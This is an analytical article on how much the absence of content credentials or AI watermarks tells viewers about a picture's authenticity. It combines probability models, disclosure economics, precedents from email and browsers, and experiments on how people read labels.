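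| Authentic items that arrive with a credential (*h*) | Absence multiplies the odds of deception by | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 34.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 84.0% |

The chance that a picture without a credential is deceptive rises mostly as *h*, the share of authentic pictures that carry one, approaches 100%. When *h* is 50%, more than nine in ten pictures without a credential are still authentic. Such a picture is more likely to be deceptive than authentic only when *h* passes about 94.7%. At 90%, every 1,000 pictures include 50 deceptive ones and 95 authentic ones that lack a credential, so a platform that removed everything without a credential would remove almost two authentic pictures for every deceptive one.

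*h* is coverage multiplied by survival, so signing more pictures is not enough to raise it that far. To reach 99%, coverage and survival would each have to be about 99.5%.

The presence of a credential can be useful much sooner than its absence. Finding one multiplies the odds that the item is authentic by *h*/*f*. If 5% of authentic items and 0.1% of deceptive ones have a credential, finding one multiplies the odds of authenticity by 50, while finding none multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.05. A newspaper can therefore benefit from signing its pictures long before anyone should be suspicious of unsigned ones.

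#### Deceptive pictures with real credentials

Setting *f* to 0 makes a missing credential look more informative than it is. Some deceptive pictures are real photographs with false captions, and these may have valid credentials. Suppose 80% of deceptive items are such photographs and have credentials as often as honestly presented ones, while the other 20% have none. If *h* is 90%, *f* is 72%, and finding no credential raises the probability of deception from 5% to about 13%, rather than to 34.5%.

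*f* could also rise if viewers begin to distrust unsigned pictures, because deceivers would then have more reason to photograph a screen with a signing camera or buy a stolen key. With *h* at 90% and *f* at 50%, a missing mark raises the probability of deception to about 21%. A mark also becomes much weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of authenticity by only 1.8.

#### Averages that are wrong for witnesses

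Using a single value of *h* for all photographs can badly mislead a viewer about a particular one. Suppose staff photographers took 900 of 1,000 genuine news pictures and bystanders took the other 100, and that 98% of the staff pictures but only 10% of the bystanders' arrive with a credential. The average is 89.2%, so a missing credential seems to multiply the odds of deception by about 9. For a picture supposedly taken by a bystander, the correct figure is 1.1. A general rule against unsigned pictures would exclude 108 of the genuine pictures, 90 of them taken by bystanders.

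Access to signing tools is uneven, so differences like this are likely. World Privacy Forum reports that one camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions in certain cameras only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. Under that plan, a freelancer with the same camera could not use it to sign photos.

Checkers can also make signed content look as though it has no known source. An electoral researcher who used C2PA on an election observation mission reported warnings that the content's origin was "unknown", which appeared because the certificates were not on an approved list. The researcher expected such warnings to confuse people and cause distrust, according to World Privacy Forum. The formula counts these pictures as having no valid credential, although the observers had signed them.

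### No watermark, so perhaps real

For the opposite inference, let *m* be the share of synthetic items whose watermark the checker detects. If the checker never reports a watermark on an authentic item, all authentic items give a clean result, and so does a share 1 − *m* of synthetic ones. Therefore:

- odds of authenticity afterwards = odds before × 1 / (1 − *m*)

Here "authentic" means only that AI did not make the item. A good detector raises so few false alarms that they would hardly change the result.

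Suppose 80% of synthetic pictures come from generators that add a watermark, and the checker finds 95% of those watermarks. Then *m* is 76%, and a clean result multiplies the odds of authenticity by about 4.2. A viewer who first thought the flood picture was equally likely to be real or synthetic should now give it an 81% chance of being real.

But a person who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If 10% of deceivers' pictures come from generators that add one, *m* is 9.5%, and a clean result multiplies the odds by 1.1. The same viewer should go from 50% to about 52%. A better detector hardly helps. Rijo cites a Google test in which the detector for SynthID-O, the partner version of the watermark, found 99.72% of watermarks even after severe edits. With that detector, the multiplier would still be only 1.11, because 90% of the deceivers' pictures never had a watermark.

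Both values of *m* can be true at once, for different people. Suppose that of 1,000 synthetic pictures, people made 900 for fun or work and 100 to deceive. If 90% of the harmless pictures come from generators that add a watermark, the checker finds watermarks on about 770 of them but on only nine or ten of the deceptive ones. Overall it catches 78% of synthetic pictures, but deceptive pictures make up 41% of those it misses, compared with 10% of all the synthetic pictures. A checker's overall catch rate can therefore be accurate and still be of little use to someone worried about fraud.

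*m* also depends on the file's age. According to the help text for Google's public detector, which Rijo summarises, a synthetic file may lack a watermark because someone made it before its generator adopted SynthID. A clean result on a picture from 2023 is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on a new one.

#### When both marks are missing

Many files have neither a credential nor a watermark, so the two inferences compete. If every deceptive picture is synthetic, and the absence of one mark does not make the absence of the other more or less likely, the combined effect is:

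- odds of deception afterwards = odds before × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *h*)

With *h* at 5%, *f* at 0 and *m* at 9.5%, the multiplier is 0.95, and a 5% probability of deception becomes 4.8%. The two absences almost cancel out. So when a checker finds nothing on a stripped news photograph or on a fabrication from an open-weight model, the viewer has practically no reason to change their mind about either.

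### When buyers can treat silence as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which a seller knows something that a buyer does not and can either prove it or keep quiet. A well-known result is that the buyer can safely assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label the box with any true statement, such as "at least three apples", or leave it blank, but may not lie. If buyers paid for 50 apples, the average, whenever a box had no label, every seller with more than 50 would add a label to get a better price. The remaining unlabelled boxes would hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 would label theirs too. This process, which economists call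 unravelling, would continue until only sellers with empty boxes had nothing to gain from a label. Buyers can therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, when a platform label has room for only one or two facts, a fact may be missing only because there was no space for it.

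If the argument about apples also held for pictures, honest photographers would all show their credentials without a law requiring it, and viewers could dismiss any picture that lacked them. Grossman, writing partly about disclosure laws, argued that a ban on lying can be enough when claims are easy to prove.

That argument works only if the seller has the proof, the buyer knows the seller has it, and nobody can fake it. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can detect concealment. Milgrom suggests a more realistic version, in which nobody can verify how much data the seller has, but does not work it out.

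Even when the conditions hold, people may not draw the inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which many participants were not suspicious enough of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

### When honest senders have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. One possible answer is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

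Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set out the model. A manager learns the company's value *X* with probability *q*, and *X* has an average of *μ*. The manager discloses the value if it is above a threshold *t* and otherwise says nothing. In equilibrium, *t* is also the value that investors assign to a company whose manager is silent. It satisfies

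- (1 − *q*)(*μ* − *t*) = *q* × E[max(*t* − *X*, 0)]

where E means the average over all possible values of *X*. The left side measures how far silent managers who know nothing raise the average above *t*, and the right side how far managers who are hiding bad news lower it. At the equilibrium value of *t* the two balance.

Grossman's apples illustrate the effect. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, but only some sellers know how many are in theirs. If we treat the number as continuous, the equation gives *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *q*.

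| Sellers who know what is in the box (*q*) | Apples a buyer should expect in an unlabelled box |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 5% | 49 |

When hardly any sellers know how many apples their boxes hold, an unlabelled box is worth almost as much as an average one. Even when 99% know, it is worth nine apples, because buyers can't tell the few sellers who don't know from those hiding a nearly empty box. In Dye's model, as in the credential formula, silence is damning only when almost everybody could have spoken. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the same pattern in several later models, where unravelling fails because the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove a lack of it.

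A photojournalist whose old camera cannot sign images is like the seller who does not know what is in the box. The photojournalist cannot prove this, and a deceiver can tell the same story about a fake. The analogy is imperfect because a seller in Dye's model hides real but unfavourable evidence, while most deceivers have no credential to show. But viewers, like buyers, have difficulty telling honest silence from deceptive silence.

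#### Senders with a reason to stay silent

Some honest people could show a credential but have good reason not to. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this case and Dye's as versions of the same model. Each sender has a private cost of disclosure, *c*, and discloses a value *x* only if *x* − *c* is at least the price they would get by staying silent. Dye's model is the special case in which *c* is zero for senders who have evidence and infinite for those who have none to disclose.

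This fits photographs better than Dye's original version does. The obstacle to disclosure is insurmountable for the owner of the old camera and negligible for a staff photographer whose phone signs automatically. For a witness to police violence who might be traced, it is possibly very large but not insurmountable. To viewers, the witness's unmarked file looks the same as a fraudster's. Bertomeu and colleagues find that disclosure increases as these obstacles fall, so protecting witnesses' privacy could also make a missing credential more informative, because honest people would have fewer reasons to leave it out.

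A test of the model on company managers' earnings forecasts found high average costs that varied a lot between companies. Photographers' costs may follow a different pattern, but they seem at least as likely to vary.

#### Guarantees in place of proof

Grossman suggests that sellers who cannot prove quality directly can offer a warranty against something the buyer can observe later, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty.

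A photo agency could vouch for a picture that has no credential by promising to compensate a newspaper if the picture turns out to be fake. The newspaper would learn something from an agency's refusal, even if no camera had ever signed a picture. This could work between businesses that have contracts and can sue each other. An anonymous social media account has nothing to lose by making the same promise, so viewers would have no reason to trust it.

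### A publisher that signs everything

A missing credential can be informative even while most of the world's pictures have none, because the relevant *h* is the one for the group a picture claims to belong to. A single publisher can bring *h* close to 100% for its own pictures.

Suppose a newspaper signs every picture it publishes and says so publicly. It does not need new cameras, because it can sign old photographs and agency pictures when it publishes them. The signature would establish that the newspaper published the picture, though not how it was taken. A reader who suspects that someone has put the newspaper's name on a fake needs to know whether the newspaper published it.

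Announcing a policy of signing pictures matters as much as signing them. Dye assumes that investors know *q* but, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out, doesn't explain how they learned it. Viewers of unmarked pictures likewise need some way to learn *h*. A newspaper that announces its policy in effect publishes *h* for its own pictures. The policy should give a start date and list any exceptions, because even a few exceptions can greatly weaken the inference that an unmarked picture is fake. A missing credential multiplies the odds of a fake by 100 if 1% of the newspaper's genuine pictures arrive without one, but by only 20 if 5% do.

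Those figures also depend on where the reader finds the picture. Suppose the newspaper signs every picture it publishes, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a picture with its logo is fake. On a site that preserves 98% of credentials, finding none raises that probability to about 93%. On a social network that strips 95% of them, it rises only to about 21%. The newspaper could reduce this problem by keeping fingerprints of everything it publishes and letting people search them. If the search reliably finds even altered copies, a failed search would be good evidence that the newspaper never published the picture.

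Software could check every picture that uses the newspaper's name against the newspaper's signing policy before people share it. Readers can already visit the newspaper's website, and the newspaper can deny publishing a fake, but a denial comes after somebody has noticed the fake and asked about it. The software check saves time more than it supplies new evidence, but time can be important when a false picture is spreading quickly.

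### Courts and insurers that require signed capture

An insurer can get nearly all its customers to sign their pictures by requiring them to photograph damage with an app that adds a credential. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent, 98% of honest customers send signed pictures, and 20% of fraudsters get misleading pictures signed. An unsigned claim then has about a 68% chance of being fraudulent. That would justify sending someone to inspect the damage but not refusing the claim automatically, because almost a third of unsigned claims would come from honest customers who had trouble with the app.

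A fraudster may also use the app correctly to photograph old damage or damage to someone else's car, so the insurer still has to check what the signed pictures show.

A court has less control over how people make the evidence it receives. It could reasonably expect signed video from police body cameras, because the police choose the equipment and know in advance that a court may need the recordings. A bystander who films an arrest doesn't know this in advance. Requiring a credential afterwards would exclude genuine recordings without producing more signed ones, since nobody can film the event again.

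Milgrom lists courtroom battles among the situations that the persuasion model could describe. Courts have an advantage over ordinary viewers because lawyers can ask questions. If a witness says that a picture came straight from the camera app of a Pixel 10, the opposing lawyer can point out that the app signs every photograph. The witness then has to explain why the credential is missing. The explanation may be innocent, for example that a messaging app stripped the credential from the file, and the lawyer can ask for the original from the phone. These questions reduce the uncertainty in Dye's model because they help establish whether the witness ever had the evidence.

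### A generator that looks for its own mark

A missing watermark can also help an AI company judge whether a picture came from its own systems. If the company marks every picture it makes, *m* for those pictures depends only on whether the watermark survives and the detector finds it. In Google's test of severe combined edits, the SynthID-O detector found about 98% of watermarks. If such a detector found no watermark, the odds that the picture did not come from that company would be multiplied by about 50.

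This is useful to a company investigating a complaint about its generator, but less so to a viewer who wants to know whether a picture is real. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the flood picture came from Google's tools, a 30% chance that it came from generators that add no watermark, and a 40% chance that it is a real photograph. If Google's detector finds nothing, the chance that the picture came from Google falls below 1%. The chance that it is real rises only to 57%, because a real photograph and a picture from the other generators would both lack Google's watermark.

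The calculation also assumes that nobody has removed the watermark on purpose. If half of the people who might have posted such a picture from Google's tools had first used a removal attack that always works, *m* would be 49%, and a clean result would leave an 18% chance that the picture came from Google. A company should therefore be more cautious about denying responsibility for a picture used in a serious fraud than for one shared in an ordinary family chat, even if the detector gives the same result for both.

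A missing watermark would tell a viewer more if companies shared a watermark or combined their detectors, since each generator they add removes one possible explanation for the missing mark. The content could still have come from a generator that never adds a watermark.

### What email does about missing signatures

Email already has a version of the declared signing policy. Under a standard called DMARC, the owner of a domain can publish a policy for messages that claim to come from that domain but fail authentication, asking mail services to take no special action, treat them as suspicious or reject them. A message passes if it was signed with the domain's key or sent from a server the domain has approved, provided the authenticated domain matches the one in the "From" line.

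A bank can benefit from a strict policy even if few other companies have one, because the policy applies only to messages that use the bank's name. But its customers' mail services must check the policy and follow it. Similarly, a newspaper's signing policy would be useful before most newspapers had one, but only if social networks or browsers checked for it.

DMARC also lets a domain owner start by asking mail services only for reports on which messages pass or fail. These reports help the owner find genuine messages that fail, such as those from a forgotten billing system, and fix the problem before asking anyone to reject messages that fail. A newspaper would need similar reports from platforms to know how many of its own pictures arrive without a credential. Without them, it might discredit some of its own work by announcing that unsigned pictures are fake.

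Forwarding can break an email's authentication, much as resizing can break a photograph's credentials. A mailing list that adds a footer to each message can invalidate the sender's signature, and because the message now comes from the list's server, the server check may fail too. A strict policy can then block legitimate mail. Platforms alter pictures far more routinely, so a strict policy on signed pictures would wrongly reject many more of them unless platforms first started preserving credentials.

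### How browsers came to warn about missing encryption

Browsers offer a different precedent, because they now warn people about a missing protection across the whole web. Unlike the older HTTP, HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. For years, Google Chrome marked HTTPS sites as secure and showed a neutral symbol for HTTP sites.

In *Moving towards a more secure web*, Schechter (September 2016) announced that Chrome would gradually begin to mark HTTP pages as not secure. According to FedScoop, HTTPS had recently passed 50% of Chrome's page loads worldwide. Schechter wanted to go slowly because users did not see a missing "secure" icon as a warning and soon ignored warnings that appeared too often.

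Chrome therefore started where an insecure connection could do the most harm. From January 2017, it warned about HTTP pages that collected passwords or credit card numbers. VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July* recounts that in October 2017 Chrome extended the warning to HTTP pages where users had entered any data, and to all HTTP pages in private browsing windows. In February 2018, Google's *A secure web is here to stay* announced that every HTTP page would get the warning from July. At the time of the announcement, HTTPS protected over 68% of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows.

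When the full warning arrived, HTTPS protected 76% of Chrome traffic on Android, up from 42% when Google announced its plan, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. On ChromeOS, the share rose from 67% to 85% over the same period. Of the 100 most popular sites, 83 used HTTPS by default, up from 37. The coming warning probably encouraged some sites to switch, but the figures do not show how many would have switched anyway.

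Credentials on about 80% of pictures are probably too few for platforms to start warning about missing ones. Suppose 5% of pictures are deceptive and none of those are signed. By the credential formula, a picture without a credential would then have an 18% chance of being deceptive if 76% of authentic pictures were signed, and a 26% chance if 85% were. At either level, more than 70% of the warnings would be on authentic pictures.

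Chrome's warning avoided this problem because it described the connection, which the browser can observe directly. Every page it marked "Not secure" lacked encryption, even if the site was honest. A label that said only "No credential found" would be equally accurate, but one that said or implied "Possibly fake" would be a guess about the picture's origin, and credentials would need to be much more widely adopted for that guess to be right most of the time.

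Website owners could also respond to Chrome's warning by setting up HTTPS, which would remove it from every page they served, including the old ones. A photographer, by contrast, cannot add a capture-time signature to a picture already taken. A newspaper can add its own signature to an old photograph, but many of the people who took the pictures already online are anonymous, dead or unaware that signatures are wanted.

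Platforms could still copy Chrome's gradual approach. They might begin with pictures that use the name or logo of a publisher with a declared signing policy, and with paid advertisements, where they can require advertisers to identify themselves and sign their files. In both cases *h* could be high long before it was high for pictures in general, and warnings would be rare enough for people to notice them.

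### Pictures that claim no source

Both comparisons fail for a large class of pictures. An email has a "From" line and a web page has an address, so software can look up the sender's policy or check the site's certificate. A reposted picture may have no caption, logo or named photographer. Software then has no publisher's policy to look up, and a viewer has no particular reason to expect a credential.

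An attacker can exploit this. If a newspaper announces that it signs everything, the attacker can leave the newspaper's name off a fake protest picture and say that a friend of a friend took it. The policy still keeps the fake from benefiting from the newspaper's reputation. But few genuine pictures from bystanders have credentials, so the missing credential is almost no evidence that the picture is fake.

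## How people judge marked and unmarked content

Most people are more likely to judge an unmarked picture by the marked items around it than by calculating odds, so a label on one post can change what they believe about the next.

### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied how people judge news headlines with and without fact-checkers' warnings. In the summer of 2017 they showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans on an online work platform. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1.

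| Headlines | Average rating in the group without warnings | Average rating in the group with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| False, no warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, no warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

Putting warnings on some headlines made people believe the headlines without warnings slightly more, whether those were true or false. This implied truth effect was about a third as large as the drop in belief for headlines with a warning. Of the participants who were asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

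People had reason to put more trust in the headlines without a warning, because 12 of those 18 were true, compared with 12 of all 24. The harm is that people also trusted the six false ones more.

A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and put a more obvious warning, a red "FALSE" stamp, on three quarters of the false ones. The stamp reduced willingness to share those headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but raised it to 36.2% for the false headlines without a stamp. The increase occurred even though the researchers had told participants in advance that unchecked headlines would have no stamp.

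A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true headlines. The effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps. A positive mark on some items can therefore make people a little more wary of the rest. Credentials might do the same to unsigned photographs, although a "TRUE" stamp is a much stronger endorsement than a record of origin.

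### AI labels and the pictures without them

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested how AI labels affect unlabelled pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users six real news photographs and six pictures made or altered with AI. Some participants saw three of the AI pictures labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone rated how likely it was that the events shown had happened.

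Each label reduced belief in the pictures that carried it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for AI pictures, which was not. The experiment was too small to establish that these two increases differ. If larger studies find the same pattern, partial labelling will mostly help people believe real photographs, which is less worrying than helping them believe fakes.

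*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which describes two experiments with 11,044 respondents, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic pictures. It attributes this to two reactions that cancelled out, as seeing labels made people assume that unlabelled pictures were human-made but also made them more suspicious of pictures in general. This is plausible, but measuring two opposing reactions separately usually requires stronger assumptions than measuring their combined effect.

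*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Labels in a feed make people aware that they are looking at such a mixture. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a probability sample of UK adults that an AI label on a text did not make people more worried about misinformation in general.

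#### False stories with real photographs

The most troubling result, from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), concerns real photographs with false captions. The researchers showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. They paired true and false claims with real and AI-generated pictures in equal numbers, to test whether labels helped people judge the claims or just made them distrust anything with a label.

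In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But labels also made them less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. People who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure of that ability, compared with 0.47 without labels. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what a policy against misinformation is meant to achieve. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on text headlines that found no such spillover, and suggest that pictures may affect people differently.

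Participants also had trouble judging how complete the labelling was. In one group, every AI picture had a label and no real photograph did, yet 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Even so, a platform that labelled everything correctly might not be able to convince its users that it had.

### How people read a credential

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of credential displays, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate posts in an imitation of Twitter, then to rate the same posts again with provenance information that they could open. For about half of the participants, some posts had an incomplete or invalid provenance record. The table shows how that group's ratings changed on a five-point scale. An honest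 post is one whose picture or video supported the claim made with it.

| Provenance record | Trust in honest posts | Perceived accuracy of honest posts | Trust in deceptive posts | Perceived accuracy of deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

A normal record moved people towards the truth in both cases, mainly by revealing when somebody had combined several pictures into one. Faulty records lowered trust whether or not the post was honest. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a record with that of the content. Ordinary recompression can invalidate a credential, and an honest newspaper could lose more trust from a broken credential than it would gain from a working one.

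Only two posts had an incomplete record and only two had an invalid one, so the exact figures may not apply to other pictures. Some of the change could also come from people rating the same post twice. But trust in one honest news article fell 1.13 points further among people who saw an invalid record than among those who saw a normal one, and rating it twice can't explain that difference.

#### Whether people take a signature as proof

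The same study gives mixed evidence on whether people treat a valid record as proof of truth. Provenance information lowered belief in deceptive posts with normal records, so people did not believe every post that had a valid record. But for non-composited lifestyle posts, it raised perceived accuracy by 0.21 points without bringing people's judgments closer to the truth on average, probably because it also raised belief in posts with real pictures and misleading captions.

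Publishers may benefit from credentials even if readers misunderstand them. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway previews of news articles, some with C2PA labels on the pictures, and found that the labels increased trust in the news platforms (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*). Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reports a more limited result from the BBC. Displaying provenance significantly increased trust among people who did not use the BBC, but made little difference to its existing users, who already trusted it.

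It is reasonable for people to trust a picture more when there is evidence that a reputable publisher published it. It would be a mistake to trust every picture with a valid signature in the same way. Some of C2PA's supporters have made that mistake more likely. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional materials and public statements have sometimes overstated what the technology can do.

### The cost to honest people without credentials

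WITNESS, a human rights organisation, has long warned against making provenance a condition of being believed. People who record abuses may not have a device that can sign their footage, and some must stay anonymous to stay safe. If viewers become suspicious of unsigned footage, these people will lose credibility first, even though they may have the most important evidence.

One reply to this objection is that people can sign content without revealing who they are, as the Pixel 10's anonymous signatures and C2PA's redaction rules show. This partly answers the objection, because a witness who can afford such a phone and trusts its protections could sign safely in many situations.

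Signing a picture anonymously does not hide what is in it. The camera angle may show which window the witness was standing at, and the time of capture may narrow the list of people who could have been there. Police who seize the phone may find the original. Viewers also cannot tell from an anonymous signature whether the phone's owner is reliable, and anonymous signing does not help someone with an old phone.

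Viewers already doubt many real photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a real wire-service photograph or a similar AI-generated picture. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who thought their picture was AI-generated were also about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was real. The researchers attribute this to the belief itself, but they did not assign beliefs at random, so some people may have suspected the photograph because they already disliked the outlet.

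### The liar's dividend

When doubt is widespread, a person can more easily benefit from dismissing a genuine recording as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes how awareness of AI fabrication lets people reject authentic evidence by saying that it looks like AI. The official in the protest photograph would not need to forge a watermark if calling the photograph fake worked as well.

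The best-known experimental evidence for the liar's dividend comes from five experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about it, but little or none when people had seen a video. This is good evidence that the dividend exists and that video once limited it. The experiments predate widely available realistic AI video, so video may offer less protection now.

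Credentials could reduce the liar's dividend for some evidence and increase it for the rest. If the protest photograph has a trusted credential from the photojournalist's phone, the official has to explain how someone faked it. If a bystander took the only picture, the official can ask why it has no credential when so many others do. This argument is weak for most bystanders' pictures, but it may persuade people who don't know how rarely such pictures have credentials.

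### What to show when there is no mark

A platform that finds no mark can show nothing, state that it found no information, or warn the viewer.

The simplest choice is to show only positive results, as YouTube does when it displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose C2PA data supports it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues favour certifying authentic content as well as labelling AI content, partly because their participants were more inclined to reject true claims than to accept false ones. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 papers that found a similar bias. However, viewers can still draw their own conclusions from a missing label, as they did in the headline experiments.

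Pennycook and colleagues found that adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, but they stamped the same share of true and false headlines, so an unstamped headline was equally likely to be either. Using both positive and AI labels might not work as well on a real platform. Deceivers can avoid AI labels and many honest photographers have no credentials, so nothing keeps the labeled shares of honest and deceptive content equal.

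Viewers may take a notice such as "No Content Credentials found" as a failed check. It would also appear on almost every picture until credentials become common, so people would probably learn to ignore it. The notice makes more sense in a checker, where someone has asked about a picture. It could include an explanation that most genuine pictures also lack credentials. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on whether such explanations keep people from misreading labels. The headline experiment is discouraging, but its participants read the explanation once at the start, not beside each item.

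Warnings do the most harm when they are wrong. The reaction to invalid records in Feng and colleagues' study suggests that a warning on an honest photograph could do more harm than a credential could undo. This is another reason to warn about missing credentials only in cases such as when the publisher has a declared signing policy. If a credential is invalid, the platform should explain that resizing or recompression may be the cause.

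More detail may help people who want to investigate. LeeYouk and Karahalios built a feed in which creators could show their source images, explain why they used AI and mark the regions it had changed. In a test with 15 viewers, people used this information to judge posts, but those who thought well of the disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. Credential displays need to make that distinction clear. However, study participants are likely to be more patient than people scrolling through a feed.

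Young and colleagues advise public checkers to consider showing only high-confidence results. They also want C2PA to promote research-based display standards, so that a mark means the same thing on every platform. Feng and colleagues found no significant differences between the icons and names they tested, which suggests that a better symbol will not be enough.
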